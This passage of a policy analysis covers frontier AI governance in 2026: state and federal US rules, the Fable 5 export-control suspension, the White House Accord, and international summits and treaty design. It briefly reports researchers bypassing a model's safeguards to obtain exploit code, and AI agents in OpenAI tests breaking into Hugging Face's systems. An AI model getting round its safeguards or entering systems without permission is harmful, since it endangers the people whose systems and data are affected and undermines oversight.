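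Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already pledged to withhold models whose risks they couldn't reduce to an acceptable level. The ban in the first version of the RAISE Act would have turned much the same promise into law, but it was removed. CSIS thinks such clauses probably disappeared because of industry opposition. This partly fits forestalling, since companies kept control of a decision they had said they would make responsibly. Showing that the promise itself prevented the law would require evidence that Hochul or the legislators gave way because companies had already made it, but Hochul's stated objection was that the bill was too vague.

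The weaker laws may now make stronger ones harder to pass. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and New York quickly moved towards it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, which gives companies a reason to resist any state that sets different rules. But Illinois copied the same text and added an audit only nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, so the benchmark hasn't stopped states from going further when the largest developers are willing to accept the stricter rules.

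## How has US federal AI policy moved between voluntary and compulsory?

Presidents made most federal AI policy themselves, so it has been easier to change than the frontier AI duties in California, New York and Illinois, which state legislators would have to pass another law to undo. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to give the Commerce Department their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

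In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting a regular requirement, but it had not finished the regulation when the president revoked the order. Repealing a finished regulation would normally have taken months of public notice and comment, whereas revoking the order required only the president's signature. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months.

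Voluntary testing lasted longer. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a new office in the Commerce Department test their models before release. Trump's officials renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued the testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of such work by June 2026. Neither side had much reason to stop, since the government learned what new models could do and the companies got expert testers. The agreements were also easy for the companies to accept because they gave the government no power to hold back a model.

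### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift among administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but held off because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed a similar one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

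The executive order told agencies to design a voluntary review of frontier AI models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to those models 30 days before release, so that the government can find and fix weaknesses the models might exploit. The order states that it does not create any "governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

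| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those the National Security Agency's director designates |
| What the government receives | Notice of training and the company's test results | The model itself, 30 days before release |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Crowell & Moring call the 2026 order the federal government's most far-reaching venture into the AI market. That is a fair description of its requests to companies, which went further than Biden's. But developers could legally refuse them, so the order did not turn voluntary commitments into binding rules.

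Officials then worked on the details mostly in private. The White House sent draft standards to the leading developers in July but had published none by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House was also considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

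### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

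Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", when a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. The directive therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was presumably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the Commerce Department's power over civilian technology. Congress exempted decisions under it from most of the usual requirements for public notice, comment and court review, which helps explain how officials could act three days after a release. Congress wrote the act to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and it contains no test of whether an AI model is safe for the public.

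Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that the government had given the company no detailed written support for its position. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. However, these were the company's own tests, and in the first days officials couldn't rule out that the bypass would also unlock something worse.

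On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt warnings about new bypasses, and computing power for research. Anthropic doesn't present these promises as conditions of the model's return, so it is unclear how many of them officials had demanded. It also asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. That request is unsurprising, since Anthropic had just lost its newest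 product for 18 days under a rule that affected none of its rivals.

Trump ordered agencies to design the 30-day review only a week before Fable 5's release, so Anthropic can't have lost access to the model for skipping it. But the episode gave developers a strong reason to accept later invitations to submit models for review. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $30 million in sales and a sudden suspension costs $150 million. If submitting a model reduces the chance of a suspension from 30 to 5 per cent, it saves the company an expected $37.5 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the company will submit the model even though nobody can order it to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

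Export control is a poor substitute for a safety rule because it depends on who is using a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. Export controls would also have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face that July, since OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests. And because the government had no published standard for suspending or restoring a model, other developers couldn't tell how to avoid a suspension.

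### The White House Accord

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the White House chose another voluntary commitment. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

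- Internal controls, which monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and stop them from getting into computer systems without permission.
- An internal team, which makes sure the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
- An independent external auditor, who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

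The Accord carries no penalties, and Trump described it as "self-policing". It says that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", but sets no date for doing so.

A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines with them, which CNA (2026) listed, citing a White House statement.

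| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines made the Accord more precise but no more binding. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to judge the quality of the company's minimum standards, because they are internal.

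The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to liability under competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals who agree to slow down may be restricting competition illegally, but a statute requiring all of them to wait would largely remove that problem. Developers who want to slow down together therefore have a reason to prefer a law to a pledge.

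### How a pledge can have legal effect without a statute

Breaking the Accord isn't an offence in itself, but a company that broke it might still end up in court.

One way to enforce a voluntary promise is through the law against deception, which the Federal Trade Commission can use against a company that breaks its own privacy code and could use against one that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. Investors can make a similar complaint under securities law. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, which made the company more exposed to these claims. But a company can usually avoid such claims by announcing that it has dropped the promise. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, so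 he may hesitate to bring a case that would embarrass the group.

A company that had been honest could still be liable for negligence, because a common precaution can become part of the standard of reasonable care. Someone harmed by a model could cite what all six signatories had promised, and would have a stronger argument once most of them had hired auditors.

Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug operators didn't supply radios. A claimant would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm. That could be difficult if the precaution was an audit, because a competent auditor might have missed the fault too.

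Government purchasing offers a more direct route. If agencies wrote the four layers into their contracts, a supplier that ignored them would be in breach. A supplier that lied about them to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which also lets employees sue on the government's behalf. OpenAI included a purchasing condition in its June policy blueprint. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a condition works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows, so the office would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

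### Three proposals for a federal law

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none was law.

The oldest proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They split it into separate bills to suit House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors.

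*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license private bodies to check them. Unlike the state laws, the act would make companies report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues compare the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

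| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Private bodies with a government licence | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | Needs government approval before release | Must meet safety standards the government sets |
| Power to block | Emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Refusal of approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency halting orders |
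| Stronger state laws | Overridden in the July version, kept in the revised one | Kept | Kept |

The most important difference between MONITOR and FRONTIER is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under MONITOR the model stays unreleased, while under FRONTIER the company can release it. An understaffed agency would therefore delay harmless models under MONITOR and miss dangerous ones under FRONTIER. Both acts also need a new industry of private assessors. In discussing OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. This argument favours SAFE AI, provided Congress pays for the testers.

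SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

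A fourth bill defines its scope in a way that misses the case that inspired it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or stop an AI system. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

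### Should a federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

The administration tried to weaken state AI laws before Congress had any of these proposals. In December 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules and to consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that the order alone could not repeal a state law, because federal preemption needs an act of Congress or another valid federal rule that conflicts with the state's. In March 2026 the White House published its own recommendations for national legislation, as CSIS notes.

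For three years, the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but not those on how people use them. In a letter reported by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet, but harmful overall because it preempted state laws.

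The July version of FRONTIER also barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said federal law would take over the areas covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By 19 November, Trahan was proposing to override only weaker state laws, so that the federal rules would set a minimum standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

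A federal floor leaves the Illinois audit in place and lets other states go further, but someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, a state law might give companies 72 hours to report an incident but count only incidents that injure someone, while the federal law allows 15 days but also counts stolen model weights. Each is stricter in one respect. Unless Congress says how to compare them, companies and states will have to settle the question in court.

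### The September bill and the November elections

The bill with the most senior support in 2026 did not advance as far as these proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 14 September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the effort to Republican majority leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz.

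That same day Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had just said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, judged that a deal on the bill was a long way off. Trump's opposition gave Republicans a strong reason to hold back, and the two parties also hadn't settled their differences.

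Trump signed the Accord two weeks after rejecting regulation, and its "over time" wording would suit someone who wanted to prevent a law. The Accord came after the September failure, so it can't have caused it. At most, it reduced the pressure to try again before the elections.

The companies' own position is less clear. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER, might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release, and could prevent stronger rules later. Six weeks later Dario Amodei publicly asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent auditors with employee-like access, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He may have changed his mind after the criticism or the election,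 or Anthropic may have thought in October that only a weak bill could pass. The wording Anthropic proposes for the next bill will be better evidence of its position than Amodei's essay.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

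These majorities make a federal law more likely, but Democrats can't pass one alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The old Congress's unfinished bills lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

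## Are governments' joint AI declarations turning into treaties?

A US law could do little about the models that Chinese companies train in China. Restraining developers in both countries would take an agreement between governments. Since 2023, governments have started toward one with joint declarations, much as they once did on nuclear testing.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The governments that signed its declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but none of them promised to restrict anything.

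In Seoul the following May, ministers were more precise, agreeing to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Their examples included a model that helps people build chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, while companies made parallel promises about their own frameworks.

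The next summit, in Paris, produced no agreement on thresholds. Its statement called for safe and trustworthy AI but dealt mainly with access, jobs and energy use. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little to address national security. The United States also refused, and Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which concentrated on access and economic growth and left security largely to voluntary measures.

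| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Most specific promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work out thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | General support for safe AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary measures |

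The declarations gained signatories as their safety commitments weakened. That fits Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow agreements, but the change of American president three weeks before the Paris summit probably mattered as much as the growing membership. The Seoul thresholds have stalled. Ministers set a date for the next stage, but that stage never happened.

The summits did leave some institutions behind. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States set up government offices to test models. Both offices still exist, although both governments have dropped "safety" from the offices' names.

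### A binding treaty with wide exceptions

One AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is legally binding in form, but it didn't come from the summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began negotiating it before the Bletchley summit. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

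The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from members of the Council. In the summer of 2025, almost a year after it opened for signature, no one had ratified it. Five is a small number compared with the 44 named states that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty before it takes effect. Five small European countries with no frontier AI developers could bring the convention into force among themselves.

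The treaty's parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge serious harm, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the treaty rates high for obligation but low for precision and delegation. Each government decides what measures are appropriate and reports to a conference of the parties, and no international court hears complaints.

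The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's duties directly or choose other measures that serve the same purpose. A government could therefore ratify the convention without placing any new limit on how a developer trains a model.

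### Military AI: fewer signatures, slower talks

Governments have made separate declarations on military AI. In February 2023, about 60 of them, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague. The United States also launched a political declaration, which more than 50 states joined. It asks them to keep military AI within international law, test it properly and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But when the conference met in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

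Negotiators have worked longest on autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that these weapons choose and attack targets without anyone approving the strike, so the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit or when. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, another framework treaty with separate protocols. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so governments could restrict autonomous weapons by adding one more.

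Experts first met on the subject in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts, which has since met under a series of limited mandates, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025). The group could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without having to agree that there would be one. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

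That November the convention's parties met in Geneva for the review conference they hold only every five years. Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Russia, the United States and Israel resisted a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), and the 128 parties decide by consensus.

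Early on 21 November, states agreed to continue the talks for two more years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the experts are now to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write the instrument itself and address its legal status. But any party can still block a recommendation. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the physicist Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

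The states that want a treaty could negotiate one without the consensus rule. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Governments frustrated with the same convention went outside it to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and in 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage most countries from acquiring them, but it would probably not bind the countries developing the most advanced ones.

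### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first talks of 2026 devoted to AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents.

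*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which were almost identical except for the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and expected the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text didn't use it.

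The leaders seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement of the channel gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). By contrast, even the loosely worded convention on nuclear accidents creates a duty to report.

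In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which would give the dialogue more substance, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, but it isn't clear whether the officials met that day. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on 19 November and covered AI.

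After that meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picks its own targets in a battle a general has ordered would meet the second standard but not the first.

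VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. In China's published account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military operations (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024, when both governments confirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The later understanding covers far more decisions, but neither government could easily hold the other to it.

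An incident channel can be useful even without any limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The hotline gave each side a way to ask whether something alarming was deliberate, though it didn't cause the treaty. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would urgently need to know whether the break-in was deliberate.

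### What would inspectors have to see?

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asks for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The US–China agreement doesn't cover such tools. Governments can't credibly agree to slow this development until they have a way to do it and to check that others are doing it too.

Arms control inspectors could count missile silos, and seismographs could detect explosions. The closest equivalent in AI is computing equipment. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies make these chips, and the chips use so much electricity that large data centres are hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check on developers, including satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers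 and inspections of chip factories.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it holds. Developers would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against the record, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. A registry would track chips from the factory so that inspectors knew which ones to sample.

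Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 calculations. A secret run on 10,000 of the chips would pass the limit in 116 days, and a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A run on only 1,000 chips would require a sample of 299 for the same chance, but would take more than three years to pass the limit. On these assumptions, the violations that matter most, those that would pass the limit soonest, are the easiest to detect by sampling.

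The method fails if the chips aren't in the registry. China is building its own chip industry, and it would have reason to distrust monitoring devices designed in America, just as Americans would distrust Chinese ones. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China suspects that the registry is a way to enforce those limits, it may prefer to keep its chips off it.

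Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today will take an eighth of that in two years. Those 1,000 chips could then train it in about five months without approaching the limit. A treaty on warheads didn't need regular revision to keep up with better methods, because warheads don't get easier to build every few months.

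Autonomous weapons are even harder to inspect. A remotely piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. According to A News, public evidence doesn't always establish how large a part a human played in a particular attack. A rule requiring human control may therefore depend on records that only the attacking army holds.

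A treaty may still be possible. In 1958, American experts overestimated how hard it would be to police a test ban, and the first strategic arms agreements limited only what satellites could already photograph. Governments could likewise start with large data centres and leave the harder questions for later. But the Soviet Union accepted inspectors mainly because Gorbachev wanted an agreement, and there is little sign of a similar change in Washington. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, the day after he met Xi, that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though he has rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

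*Pacing the Frontier* raises concerns about automated research, which would be the hardest activity for a foreign government to monitor. Counting chips can't show how much of the work AI systems are doing or how fast they are improving their successors, so an inspector would need internal records and interviews with staff. Anthropic has given METR that kind of access, but Anthropic itself chose METR and redacted key evidence from METR's report on the pace of the company's research.

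## How can a first agreement be designed to harden?

The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 missed their deadline for proposing AI danger thresholds, and their agreement attached no consequence to missing it. Drafters can specify when the parties must meet again, what happens if they fail to agree, and what a party loses by leaving, although they can't make governments or companies want a second agreement.

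Some of the best evidence on how negotiators use such clauses comes from a random sample of treaties on record with the UN, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* that one team recorded the problems each agreement had to solve, such as the temptation to cheat, while a separate team answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's design. Random sampling avoids the usual bias towards famous treaties. The data show which clauses negotiators choose, but not whether the clauses work.

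### Review dates and default rules

A review clause sets a date for the parties to consider tightening their rules, so supporters don't have to persuade everyone to reopen the subject. The review is much more useful if no single party can block the result. Parties to the ozone treaty could outvote a reluctant minority, and they used a 1992 review to speed up their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The 2026 review conference on autonomous weapons led only to more talks, because any state could block a decision.

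It also helps if the parties can act on a review without a new treaty. Lawrence and Wong considered how governments might make their Paris climate targets binding. They thought a formal amendment was politically unrealistic in the short term, and looked instead at a decision by the regular conference of the parties or a political declaration by a group of countries. These steps are easier to take than an amendment, but probably also easier to undo.

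A default rule determines what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a company would pay 5 million a year under the default and 3 million under a proposed compromise. It has a reason to accept the compromise, but if the default were no rule at all, it would have a reason to let the talks fail.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) recounts how the United States and the European Communities changed the default to finish the talks that created the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one as a single package. Developing countries could no longer keep the old terms by refusing the new ones. This produced a harder agreement, but its terms favoured the United States and Europe. Parties can also postpone a default before it takes effect, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk AI.

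### How many members should it need?

A participation threshold, such as the nuclear test ban treaty's requirement that 44 listed states ratify before it takes effect, protects members from rivals that stay outside but lets holdouts block the agreement. If each of the 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that all of them ratified and a 93 per cent chance that at least 40 did.

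The convention on reporting nuclear accidents needed only three states to join and took effect quickly, but it also required little of its members. Drafters can partly combine a quick start with more demanding duties by having duties begin at different times. Light duties, such as reporting, can bind each member immediately, while more demanding ones begin once enough competitors have joined.

### Exchanging data before there are limits

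Parties can agree to exchange data before they agree on any limits. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) traces the case for this to the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued that international institutions help states by improving the flow of information and reducing uncertainty. Koremenos's chapter *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that just over half of the agreements in her sample provide for monitoring. International organisations help to monitor 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements.

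The strategic arms treaties are the best evidence that early data can lead to stricter rules. But parties that expect a limit may distort the figures they report. If a later rule will require a 20 per cent cut from reported emissions, a factory that emits 100 tonnes can report 120 and then needs to cut only 4 tonnes instead of 20. Drafters can make such distortion harder by using data from before the talks began, or by having an outsider take the measurements.

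### Agreements that expire

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Most agreements in the sample Koremenos (2005) studies in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* have a limited duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. Koremenos argues that a limited term insures states against changes they can't foresee, and that states use it more when uncertainty is greater. A government may accept a strict rule for five years that it would refuse to accept permanently.

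With a sunset clause, opponents of a rule only have to wait for it to lapse, as New START's limits did in 2026. The clause is safer if the old rule stays in force until a new one takes effect, although a party that prefers the old rule can then delay the new one.

### Leaving the agreement

Most agreements also let a party leave early. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the sampled agreements had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which usually lets a party suspend a duty without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

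States seldom use their right to leave a treaty. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 per cent for those from 1945–49.

As Downs and colleagues' argument about undemanding treaties implies, these figures don't show that the treaties restrained anyone. Some withdrawals also aren't reversals, because some treaties require a state to leave when it ratifies a stricter replacement. Such a clause is useful in a first agreement because it prevents a gap between the two treaties. But the count leaves out threats to withdraw, which can change an agreement without anyone leaving.

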